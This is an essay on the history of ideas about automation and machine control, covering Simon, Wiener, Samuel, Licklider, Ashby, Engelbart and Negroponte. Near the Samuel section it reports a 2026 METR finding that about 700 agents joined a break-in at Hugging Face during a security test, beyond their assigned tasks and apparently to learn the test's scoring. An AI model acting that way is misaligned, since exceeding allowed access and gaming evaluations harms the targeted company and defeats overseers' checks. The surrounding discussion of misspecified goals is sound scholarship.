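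Simon applied the principle of comparative advantage to computers. If they are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies will use them for bookkeeping and employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand employees. Similarly, computers will make the investment decisions if they are a hundred times faster than executives at those but only ten times faster at settling employees' complaints. In 1960 Simon thought people had their greatest comparative advantage as flexible problem-solvers whose legs could take their brains and hands wherever they were needed. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, which cites *The Shape of Automation*, he concluded in 1965 that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity.

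A small example can test how reassuring this is. In an hour, a machine can produce 100 designs or cook 20 meals, while a person can produce 1 design or cook 2 meals. The machine is better at both jobs, but if there is only one machine, the person should certainly cook. The machine would need six minutes to cook two meals, and it could produce 10 designs in that time. An hour of the person's cooking is therefore worth 10 designs to the machine's owner, while an hour of the person's designing would add only one.

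Now suppose anyone can hire unlimited machine-hours at $1 each. A design then costs 1 cent and a meal costs 5 cents. The person should still cook, as Simon says, because an hour's cooking is worth 10 cents and an hour's designing is worth 1 cent. But nobody will pay more than 10 cents for that hour. Comparative advantage determines which job the person should take, but not whether that job pays enough to live on.

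Ten cents an hour is less miserable than it sounds, since it buys two meals, as many as the person can cook in that time. But machines don't make everything cheaper. If a room costs $5 a night, someone who used to earn $10 an hour could pay for it with half an hour's work, but at 10 cents an hour it takes fifty hours. The land under the room is no cheaper to produce, and the owners of the machines may want it too.

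Even the 10 cents would shrink if cooking also required a kitchen that rented for 10 cents an hour. A machine would then turn out 20 meals for $1.10, or 5.5 cents each. A person using the same kitchen for an hour would cook meals worth 11 cents and, after paying the rent, keep 1 cent as wages, the same as designing would have paid. If the kitchen cost any more, the person would do better to leave the cooking to the machine. Both could still be employed, as Simon promised, but many people would not work for a cent an hour.

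None of this would have looked urgent in 1960. If a computer was as fast as a hundred stenographers but cost $300 an hour, each stenographer could still earn up to $3 an hour, which was a decent wage. The computer's high price protected them, and that price was about to fall rapidly.

In *The Shape of Automation*, Simon reasoned that most of the gains from better technology end up in wages, because society can keep producing more machinery while workers remain scarce. This reasoning is sound for machines that need people to run them, like the power looms and telephone exchanges that Langlois discusses, because each new machine adds to the demand for workers. It fails for the kind of machine Simon was forecasting, which could do the whole job, including making more machines. An unlimited supply of such machines would make workers less valuable.

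In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo considers the extreme case of an economy where computing power can do all economically valuable work. People may still do some of the work, much as in Simon's account. But as computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, like the 10 cents in the cooking example, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

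Simon's critics in the 1960s mostly attacked him from a different direction. Robert Heilbroner, an economist who reviewed the book in March 1966, was troubled by the prospect of too much wealth. *Automation Anxiety* (2013), on the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse, quotes him on Simon's forecast that the average family would have $28,000 a year, in the money of 1966, soon after 2000. Why stop there, Heilbroner asked. At three percent growth the figure would be $56,000 by 2025 and $224,000 a century on, and surely people would have stopped wanting more by then. (His figures double every twenty years, which actually takes about three and a half percent.)

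Simon (1966) answered in a letter that he greatly respected people's ability to find reasonable ways to spend $112,000 "without vomiting". He granted that automation had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but not out of the labour market. Unemployment was below four percent and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress, so he concluded that economic institutions, not technology, must determine how many people have jobs. He argued that the world's economic problems came from scarcity, and that worry about automation used up attention people should save for "population, poverty, the bomb, and our own neuroses". He was just as impatient in *The Automation Bogy*, in Dissent, where he pointed out that his opponents expected people both to eat until they were sick and to have no jobs, and so no money for food.

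Simon won that exchange, at least against the idea that people would run out of wants. His forecast of $28,000 was far too high, since the average American family in 2006 had something like $12,000 in 1966 dollars, by the consumer price index. But the letter shows how little his technical forecasts had affected his economics. He cited fifty years in which machines had taken over parts of people's work as evidence about a time when they would be capable of all of it. He also expected average income to reach $14,000 in 1986, a year after he expected such machines, and then to double over the next twenty years. An economy that could manufacture its own workforce would hardly keep growing at three and a half percent a year. Simon could reply that a capability takes decades to spread, which is true, but this only delays the problem.

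An average also doesn't show who gets the money. Families could average $28,000 while wages fell to almost nothing, if a few of them owned the machines. Simon's remark about institutions suggests a remedy, since a country could spread ownership of the machines, or tax their owners and pay everyone an income. But he relied on markets to do most of the adjusting. In The New York Review of Books in 1983, Weizenbaum asked how society would support people whose jobs machines had taken if the right to feed a family depended largely on having a job.

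### Who assigns the work

Simon's reassurances concern what people will think of themselves and what they will earn, and both assume that people are still in charge. When he spoke of "how we shall use them", he took it for granted that "we" would be doing the using. Comparative advantage relies on the same assumption. It explains why two parties gain by trading if each respects what the other owns, but not why a much stronger party would trade for something it could take.

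People often told Simon that a computer can do only what it is programmed to do. He answered, as Staples reports, that this was literally true but did not mean much. The writer of a learning program has no reason to know in advance what it will learn, which problems it will solve or how. Simon used this to show that machines could be creative. It is also a good reason to wonder whether they will do what their owners want, but in the same talk he went on to ask what people wanted computers to do in the world, and what "just for fun".

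In his 1957 lecture, Simon had raised a related difficulty without pursuing it. If machines are to take on problems with vague goals, such as deciding what a good school system would be, somebody has to make the goal precise, and a machine that does so has settled part of what people want. In his 1960 example, computers make the investment decisions and executives deal with employees' grievances, because that is where each is relatively faster. Simon compared the two tasks by speed, holding the quality of the decisions constant, and on that measure the division is efficient. But he seems not to have noticed that the computers would then determine what the company builds, where it builds it and whom it employs, while the executives would handle complaints about the results.

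## Why did some researchers expect smarter machines to remain servants?

Simon took it for granted that people would be in charge, so he gave no reason why a machine cleverer than its owner would go on serving. Arthur Samuel gave one in *Science* in September 1960, in a reply to Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which the journal had printed that May. Wiener's main example was an IBM checkers program that Samuel had written, and Samuel argued from it too.

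### Wiener's warning

Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT, first gave his paper as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959. He began with the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and that Samuel Butler had been silly to predict otherwise. Wiener rejected the saying entirely. He said the machines of Butler's day had only power, while the new ones could also think and communicate to some degree.

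He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built. But a machine works so much faster than people do that they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He compared people in this position to a driver who sees a wall and reacts too late to stop the car.

Learning makes a machine harder to control. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move by measures such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and never changes the weight it gives each measure, so its opponents soon learn to trick it. Wiener described a better machine that pauses between games, reviews its past games and works out which weights would best have matched the ones it won. It then plays with those weights, and the old tricks may fail. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines were markedly better at checkers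 than the person who had programmed them, though still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. He concluded that they had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their maker.

People also need information to control a machine, and Turing's power switch would not help those who could not tell when to use it. People with locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nerves, may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Wiener thought that someone in charge of a fast machine could be in a similar state, able to turn it off but unaware of the need until too late.

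Wiener's plainest example of what could go wrong was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him, even though nothing in the factory has broken down. Wiener compared this to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory where his son worked, as consolation for the son's death in the machinery.

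The machine he imagined for nuclear war could go wrong in the same way. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and the rules for winning a game might not match what the country wanted. If people could not interfere with a machine once it had started, he advised them to be quite sure that its purpose was the one they really desired, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

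He had been saying this for more than ten years. In 1949 he drafted an article for The New York Times, which the paper did not print, predicting that machines would do what people asked, and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The newsletter Pessimists Archive quotes the draft.

The weakest part of the 1960 paper is a comparison with slavery. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman and ended up running his master's affairs. But the Greek had wishes before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence helped him satisfy them. A machine without such wishes might become more intelligent and just do its job better. A narrower version of the argument does hold up, because a master who can't follow his slave's reasoning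 has to take the slave's advice on trust, so the slave makes the decisions even if he has no wish to.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel thought Wiener's view of machines was fanciful. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He also defended the saying that Wiener had attacked: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive). He allowed only one exception, the occasional malfunction.

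Samuel argued that any intention a machine seems to have is either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or a "subsidiary" intention, which the machine derived from the programmer's by following rules the programmer also supplied. The machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. On this view, a machine can't turn on its makers, because it has no aims of its own. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

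Samuel's colleagues Newell and Simon held that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. Someone who agrees with them need not call the will an illusion, and can say instead that a mechanical system may have a will. In that case, a machine might have one too. Samuel's claim that machines have no will was surely true of the machines of 1960, but we can't infer much from it about cleverer ones.

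Samuel's account of intentions is more solid. It fits both the General Problem Solver, which derived all its subgoals from a problem that the researchers had typed in, and the bottle factory. The programmer intended the factory to produce as many bottles as possible. Running the machines all night and ordering more glass are subsidiary intentions, derived by rules that the programmer supplied. All the factory's goals came from the programmer, but pursuing them still bankrupted the owner. Samuel had explained where a machine's goals come from, which didn't answer Wiener's question of whether the goals people give a machine are the ones they mean.

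Samuel's reply is a sound argument against fearing a hostile machine, as long as all of a machine's aims come from its programmer in the way he described. It doesn't address an indifferent machine, which could do harm without a will of its own. Wiener was partly to blame for the confusion between the two, because he had written about Butler's ruling machines, a scheming slave, and a genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. These examples all suggest a creature with plans, and Samuel took them literally.

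Someone on Samuel's side could reply that a badly chosen goal is a human mistake. Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC at MIT about a decade before Fredkin, said something like this in remarks printed beside *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine interview with Wiener. Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is useful at dinner but dangerous in irresponsible hands, and said nobody would think of banning knives. But Wiener never denied that the mistake was human, and a knife, unlike a machine given a goal, does nothing more once its owner puts it down. Fano also made a comparison that fits better. He said trying to stop such machines was like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams and waterworks to control the flow.

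### What the checkers program learned

Samuel's own program is a good test of his argument. In July 1959, he reported in IBM's research journal that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than its author. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of board features that might be relevant to winning. The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and nobody told the program how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad.

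The program usually looked three moves ahead at the start of a game, and never more than twenty. From the scores of the positions it reached, it worked backwards, assuming that at each turn the opponent would choose whatever was worst for the machine and the machine would choose whatever was best for itself. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x measured a feature of the position, and each w was the weight the program gave that feature. By changing the weights, the program could change which moves it chose.

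Samuel did not let the program change one term in its scoring of positions, which counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. The program valued a king at three and an ordinary piece at two, so it would trade two kings for three ordinary pieces, or the reverse, if this improved its position. If he had reversed the term's sign, practice would have made the program better at "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. Samuel wrote that a programmer who didn't know the right sign could find it by testing, but that the experimenter must fix it because it is one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

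All this supports Samuel. His program found weights that nobody had known and made moves that he had not foreseen, but it always played to win. It also became no less obedient as it improved, which counts against Wiener's remark about intelligence and subservience. The evidence is limited, though, because the program could do nothing except move pieces on a board. It was not superhuman even at checkers. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) reported that it still could not outplay the masters.

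Samuel's saying that nothing comes out which has not been put in is harder to defend, because his checkers program produced weights that nobody had put in. He could answer that he had put in the rule for finding them, and his phrase about subsidiary intentions covers this case. On that reading, the saying is true but means little, as Simon said of a similar remark, and it does not answer Wiener's worry about surprises.

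The 1959 paper contains a small example of Wiener's other problem, a machine that achieves its stated goal but not the intended one. In checkers, two kings can nearly always beat one. Once the program had stored all such positions as wins, every move it considered would lead to another winning position, so its scores would not favor the move that brought the end of the game closer. It could delay the win indefinitely. Samuel therefore took a little off the score for each step between the present position and the future one the program expected to reach. If a win is worth 100 and each step takes off 1, a win three steps away scores 97 and a win nine steps away scores 91. The program would then hurry when it was ahead and stall when it was behind. Samuel added that several early attempts at learning had failed because they did not handle this problem properly.

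Samuel wanted the program to win, but his first scoring method gave it credit only for being in a position to win. The mistake did no harm because he could study the games, see what was wrong and change the scoring before anything depended on it. Wiener feared that people would lose this ability to find and correct mistakes in time.

Samuel had also picked an unusually easy case. He wrote that checkers suited research on learning because, among other features, it had a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he remarked that many problems of economic importance lack such rules. Checkers players already agree on what counts as winning, but the owner of a bottle factory has to decide, without set rules, how much profit matters compared with the workers' health or the state of the river.

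### Samuel's later view

IBM made its money by renting and selling computers to businesses, and managers who expected a computer to take over their firm were unlikely to order one, so the company had an interest in reassuring its customers. Pessimists Archive presents Samuel's reply to Wiener as part of the industry's resistance to him. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article written for a social scientists' journal while he worked at IBM, Samuel described artificial intelligence as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). This argument suited IBM, but Samuel may still have believed it. He was making the same case in 1981, fifteen years after he had left IBM for Stanford.

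Samuel was reassuring even though he expected much of machines. According to Burck's 1964 report of his views, he foresaw programs that would modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. He insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how. Burck's paraphrase of this point nearly repeats a sentence from the 1960 reply, so it is probably close to Samuel's own words. Samuel thought that people need a higher order of understanding to teach a machine to be intelligent than the machine will have, so they will stay ahead of it.

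This doesn't follow, because somebody who writes a program that improves itself has to understand the method of improvement, but not everything the improved program does. Samuel understood his learning routines and still lost to the program at checkers. He told Burck that it won only through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to be reassuring, but it also describes Wiener's worry about speed.

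Samuel did admit one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported him by citing other people's estimate that such a machine would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection. That total is far too high. Burck described a brain of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost $10.5 billion at those prices, less than half of what the United States spent on going to the moon. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the figure he gave. Nobody could have built such a machine in 1964 at any price, but the estimated cost was a poor reason to think that nobody ever would.

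Samuel's better reason was that nobody knew how the brain's cells were connected. He expected people's control over a mechanical brain to grow along with their understanding of it. But his 1959 paper had described a method that needs much less understanding, in which researchers start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment. Samuel thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, though only after a long time, because the networks of the day were so much smaller than an animal's. People can build a working machine this way without knowing how it works, so their control may not keep up with its abilities.

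Samuel returned to Wiener in March 1981, in comments on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he praises the old paper as level-headed but finds it complacent, because Wiener had believed that computers would always be severely limited. Wiener had written that the danger in machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not an independent will. He had therefore accepted Samuel's main premise eight years before their argument and still seen a danger. Samuel quotes the sentence but doesn't remark on this. He adds that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and regrets that Wiener did not live to see his fears prove largely unjustified.

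This was a fair description of the computers of 1981, which had done a great deal of good and had not taken over anything. But Wiener had warned about machines that learn and that act too fast for anyone to intervene. In 1964 Samuel had expected learning machines to be common in relatively few years. They still weren't common in 1981, so Wiener's warning had hardly been tested.

Developers now shape the goals of AI systems largely through training and cannot be sure beforehand which goals will result. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. According to the report, this was outside the agents' assigned tasks, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how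 the test's scoring worked. People had put in the training, so Samuel's saying is still true in a sense, but it no longer supports his conclusion that a machine's intentions must be its programmer's.

### A robot for the house and an assistant on the network

The servants that people described in detail during this period were much humbler than the machines in this argument. In the 1975 talk that Caltech printed, Fredkin described a household robot that would begin with what he called surface care: vacuuming, washing floors and perhaps tidying the yard. It would fetch its tools from a special closet, find its way using a coil wired into the house, and consult a big computer downtown when it needed to. It could also patrol at night for fires, burst pipes and burglars, and would bark at any burglars it found. Fredkin thought that making beds and rocking a cradle would be fairly easy, but that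 setting the table and washing the dishes would be hard enough that he wanted to be there to watch.

Nobody would have to program the robot. The housewife (Fredkin's word) would attach a handle to it and use it to vacuum a room, and later, when nobody was around, the robot would try to do roughly the same thing. If it missed a dirty spot, she would put the handle back on and show it. In time it would learn that a towel or a sock on the floor should go to the laundry room.

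This is a sensible way to tell a machine what one wants without putting it into words, and it answers part of Wiener's worry. It works because the robot is slow, the stakes are low and its owner can see the carpet. But a robot that has learned about towels may still remove one that someone put down to catch a leak.

Fredkin was at least as interested in the market. He thought a manufacturer that planned to make about 250,000 robots could produce them for $25,000 each, about $150,000 in today's money. He expected to sell about a million at that price, because a human servant cost more and at least a million big houses had enough work for one. If the price fell to $10,000, he thought families choosing between a robot and a second car would often choose the robot. He predicted sales of more than a trillion dollars over thirty years, and considered this conservative. At $10,000 each, that is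 100 million robots. The United States then had about 70 million households, so he must have been counting on foreign buyers or frequent replacements. He also liked that the robot would put hardly anyone out of work, since domestic servants were disappearing anyway.

Licklider, the psychologist who wrote about symbiosis, and Robert Taylor presented a more ambitious idea of a servant in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968; reprinted in Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam*, 1990). Each person on a future computer network would have an OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", named in honour of Oliver Selfridge, whose idea it was. This set of programs and data would act for its owner, deal with minor matters and protect him from "the demanding world". Licklider and Taylor expected readers to object that an OLIVER was just a secretary, and replied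 that secretaries would have OLIVERs too.

If its owner wished, an OLIVER would take notes on what he did, what he read, what he bought and where he bought it. It would keep track of which people were his friends and which were only acquaintances, and of his "value structure", meaning whom he looked up to and what he would do for whom and how urgently. It would also keep track of his employer's and the government's secrecy rules, and of who was allowed to see his files. Some of its programs would be the same as everyone else's, while others would develop peculiarities as it learned from experience in his service.

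OLIVER comes closer than any other servant of the period to what Wiener wanted. A program that knew the factory owner's priorities as well as his instructions might recognize that he wanted to avoid bankruptcy. It would also be well placed to control him, as Wiener's Greek philosopher slave controlled his master. A person who never sees the messages OLIVER handles can't tell whether it handled them as he would have. If it wrongly files an old friend among the acquaintances, he may notice only that the friend seems to have stopped writing.

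Licklider and Taylor were concerned with who would be able to afford the network, and did not discuss whether smarter machines would remain servants. They estimated that a link between Boston and Washington would cost about $16 an hour at 1968 prices, though they expected computing to become much cheaper within six years. They wrote that whether the effect on society was good or bad would depend mainly on whether being on line was a privilege or a right.

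### Servants without feelings

McCarthy suggested a different way to keep machines in their place: leaving out emotions. He argued for this most bluntly just after the period, in a July 1983 draft article, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*. He wrote that the machines of the day had almost no emotional qualities and that it would be a bad idea to give them any. He thought people had enough trouble working out their duties to each other and to animals without building robots that anyone could feel sorry for, or that could feel sorry for themselves. He asked who wants "a bunch of whining robots" that people have to jail when they behave badly.

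McCarthy advised against giving robots feelings because people would then have duties to them. He did not say that such robots would rebel. But his advice would help to keep robots as servants, since a machine that nobody can wrong has no claim to better treatment or freedom. The advice assumes that designers can choose which mental qualities a machine has. McCarthy thought they could, because each quality was a separate and difficult piece of programming.

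Unlike Samuel, McCarthy did not deny that machines have intentions. He thought saying that a machine wants something was like saying that a dog wants to go out, which helps explain the dog's behavior without committing anyone to a theory of its mind. He considered such language indispensable when a machine had several ways of reaching a goal, including some its owners didn't know about. The owners could then say only that it was trying to reach the goal. A machine could therefore want something in this sense without feeling anything.

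Leaving out feelings does not ensure that a machine wants the right things, as McCarthy's own example illustrates. He imagined a home heating system, ten or twenty years in the future, that knows what temperature each family member likes and can tell who is in the room. When several people are there, it looks for a compromise that takes into account who was most recently uncomfortable. The manufacturer's psychologists have added a formula for social rank, which the system infers from how loudly people speak. Someone sitting in an overheated room might suspect that the system considers grandpa more important and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in. The true explanation appears in small print in a technical appendix to the brochure.

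## Who pictured machines as partners, and how long was the partnership meant to last?

People who worried about computers in the 1960s often asked who would give the orders. Donald Michie titled a 1968 article *Computer: Servant or Master*. Hong quotes another writer from that year, who asked whether a human would do the machine's drudgery or be "master of a tireless, efficient slave". J. C. R. Licklider had already described a third arrangement, a partnership in which people and computers each supply what the other lacks. He is still known for this idea, but he did not expect the partnership to last.

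### The fig tree and the wasp

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would soon think together as no human brain ever had, in a partnership almost as close as the one between the fig tree and the small wasp that pollinates it. In this example, which opens the paper, the tree needs the wasp to reproduce because no other insect pollinates it, and the wasp needs the tree for food because its larvae live and feed inside the ovary of the fig. Biologists call this close union of two unlike organisms symbiosis.

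Licklider wanted a new word, "symbiosis", because he thought the existing arrangements between people and machines fell short. With most older machinery, a person supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extended the person's reach or senses. In some newer systems, engineers had tried to automate everything and failed, so a few people stayed on to do the remaining jobs. Licklider wrote that these people were "there more to help than to be helped".

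Licklider wanted computers to help while a person is still working out what the problem is. The computers of 1960 could deal only with problems that a person had stated completely in advance, and they were slow to get started. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The commander gets twenty feet of paper covered in numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore, long after the battle has ended.

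### What Licklider did all day

Licklider's evidence that people needed this help came from a study of himself. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking and found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he, as "one moderately technical person", did during working hours. He soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records, and he had to simplify the study so that it would not mostly record its own record-keeping.

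About 85 percent of J. C. R. Licklider's "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He looked things up, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures, because each experimenter had measured the speech-to-noise ratio differently. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was embarrassed that he also chose problems largely by whether he could face the clerical work.

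Licklider studied only himself and kept his own records, so we can't conclude much about scientists in general, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He hoped he wasn't typical but feared that he was. His conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a machine that did his preparation for him would still have been worth having if preparation had taken only half his time.

The figure also has a consequence that he did not discuss. If a job takes 100 hours and 85 of them are preparation, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would cut the job to 15 hours and make its user nearly seven times as productive. Beyond that point, even a much faster computer would make no difference, because the person does all the remaining work. Any further gain would require giving the machine some of the thinking.

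In the partnership Licklider described in 1960, people would choose the goals, ask the questions, think up hypotheses, set the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely events and step in when the program had no routine for something. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It could make elementary evaluations of a proposed action when there were enough statistics. It would also recognize patterns as well as it could, though Licklider expected people to remain clearly better at this. He based the division on the abilities of people and computers at the time. People could do many things in parallel and change their plans when they learned something new, while computers were fast and accurate but kept to one task at a time.

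In his paper's opening summary, Licklider wrote that people would set the goals. Several pages later, in the fuller account, he qualified this, writing that they would do so "of course, at least in the early years". He didn't explain who would set the goals afterwards.

### Ten years or five hundred

Licklider meant this qualification. He had already written that symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technology, and that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only they could do. He pointed to Herbert Gelernter's program for plane geometry, which proved theorems at about the speed of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. Such programs could rival people only in narrow areas, but he thought the General Problem Solver might remove some of the restrictions. He therefore conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration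 [thinking] to machines alone".

Licklider said he conceded this to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". He probably meant the concession and wasn't only being polite, since he counted himself among the enthusiasts by writing "other" and had just given his own reasons for thinking they might be right.

Licklider based his timetable for the partnership on the work of a study group looking at the Air Force's future research. The group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980, then twenty years away. Licklider allowed roughly five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. Either way, he expected those years to be intellectually the most creative and exciting in history.

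The subtraction is correct, but the Air Force group's date of 1980 is for the wrong event. Machines could do a good deal of useful military thinking long before they dominated thought in general, and people might go on contributing for decades in between. So 1980 was closer to a date when the partnership might begin to weaken than to one when it would end. Licklider's five years was a guess, and by allowing that the rest could last 500, he more or less admitted that he could not date the end. He didn't need to, because he was trying to persuade engineers that symbiosis was worth building, and even ten good years would have justified the effort. The difference between 10 and 500 years would matter much more to someone who wanted to know what would become of people.

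Later accounts usually leave out Licklider's concession that the partnership would end, as his own summary had. Robert Taylor, who wrote the OLIVER paper with him, introduced the memorial volume that Digital Equipment Corporation published in 1990. Taylor praised *Man-Computer Symbiosis* as a guide to decades of research but didn't mention the concession. He had good reason to dwell on the partnership, because researchers could start building on it immediately, while the concession gave them nothing to build on. From 1962 Licklider ran a program at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency that funded time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and supported some of the first American graduate programs in computer science. But anyone who knows the paper only through such praise will suppose that Licklider meant the partnership to be permanent.

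### Ashby's amplifier

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, proposed an "intelligence amplifier", a machine that would surpass its human partner from the start. TIME's *Science* column compared it to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power.

Ashby thought that solving a problem was largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. The solver has to pick one that meets the requirement from all possible numbers, sentences or pencil lines. According to Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* (reposted in 2018), people and computers both do this, and neither can do it better than chance without taking in information. The difficulty is in picking the right answer, not in generating candidates, since a long enough random sequence contains every answer.

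Ashby argued that a machine could select better than its designer if the selection was done in stages. Suppose a man wants to keep a water bath at a steady temperature, which takes 100 corrections a day, or 36,500 a year, each a choice between warming and cooling. He could make them all himself, or he could design a thermostat to make them, which might require the equivalent of 1,000 yes-or-no choices. His 1,000 choices would then produce 36,500 in a year, an amplification of about 36 times. The selection need not all come from him, because the thermostat also gets information directly from the bath.

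Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a chess program that learns from its successes and overtakes its programmer, as Samuel's checkers program did.

So Ashby expected the machine to outdo its partner. He asked whether people might use their existing powers to make a regulator with much more than human capacity, which could deal with the ills of society. Whoever made the first stage would set the goal, as the owner of the bath chooses the temperature, but a society has no agreed goal.

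The bulldozer's driver does almost none of the pushing. His part is to steer, which he can do because he sees what is in front of the blade. Similarly, a person who could never have found the solution to a puzzle can often check it in a minute. But it might take thirty years to find out whether a plan for the economy was good, and by then the machine would have made many more selections.

### Engelbart's clerk

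Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, borrowed Ashby's phrase for something quite different. In the autumn of 1945, in a Red Cross library in the Philippines, he had read an article by the engineer Vannevar Bush about machines that would help people to handle knowledge. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) asked Bush for permission to quote the article and described his own forthcoming report as "the public debut of a dream". He enclosed a plan to make human problem solvers much more effective. He thought artificial intelligence research might be the most useful guide for the early work, because it had produced problem-solving methods for machines and he wanted to find such methods for people.

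Engelbart's report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, followed in October (Engelbart, 1962). In it he recalls that people kept joking that he was after an intelligence amplifier. He first rejected the term, since he didn't intend to make anybody cleverer, but then accepted it in the sense that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person with a language, tools and methods. Such a system includes even a pencil, and his group tested how much the pencil matters by tying one to a brick and trying to write with it.

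Engelbart treated the system's work as serving human goals and subject to human motivation, purpose and will. On this view, the machine is not a separate party that could overtake the human. His first example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer he calls his clerk. The computer draws the hillside from any angle and works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

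A longer piece of fiction in the report is set several years later, when the division of labour has begun to shift. A user called Joe wants a name and a definition for a new concept, so he starts a process in which the computer is "in the executive seat" and asks him questions, choosing each one according to his last answer. In a little over a minute it produces the name, the definition and a memory aid. Joe's team also uses its computer to check the team's arguments for inconsistencies and weak points. At first people labelled their work so that the computer could navigate it, but now the computer adds labels for the people. It can also identify, from the record of a team's work, which steps contributed most and least. Engelbart imagined that this scoring would be surprisingly good for morale.

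Licklider had left people to judge the results. In Joe's laboratory, the machine judges people's arguments and, in effect, the people themselves. Joe still chooses which process to run and can reject a definition he dislikes. But people who depend on the computer to find flaws in their reasoning will not often overrule it, and if they do, they may be wrong. Engelbart had described how part of the human partner's job could pass to the machine without anyone deciding that it should.

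He seems not to have seen it as a threat, partly because the machine in his story is still much less intelligent than any assistant the team would hire. He wrote that people could start at once, without waiting for more intelligent computers, and that better machines would become part of the system as they arrived. His plan therefore sets no end date for the partnership. It also doesn't explain why a machine that was better than Joe at every step would still need him for anything except saying what the work was for.

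### A machine that questions the architect

Nicholas Negroponte, a young architect at MIT, wanted the machine to have opinions. In his 1970 book *The Architecture Machine*, he pictured computers eventually working like colleagues, according to encyclopedia.com's entry *Architecture Machine*. *Misfits and architecture machines* quotes the book's dedication, "to the first machine that can appreciate the gesture".

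Negroponte had previewed the book in 1969 in *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines*. He thought architects couldn't handle very large problems and ignored small ones, and he cited an estimate that professional designers were involved in less than 5 percent of American housing. He thought a computer that merely sped up architects' existing work would give the country more bad architecture. He proposed a machine that would sit in the architect's office, learn from the architect and eventually observe the city directly, so that it would know things the architect hadn't told it and could challenge him.

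Negroponte applied Ashby's remark about random sequences to a group of monkeys with pencils. Given time, they would draw plans for all the great works of architecture, but along the way they would also draw Levittown, the mass-produced suburb outside New York. So the machine had to be selective. It would begin with rules of thumb, store its responses to familiar problems such as parking and plumbing, turn some of them into habits, and forget what was out of date. A reward selector would favour whatever its "teacher" liked. The teacher might be the architect, the building's residents or some other device that monitored the work.

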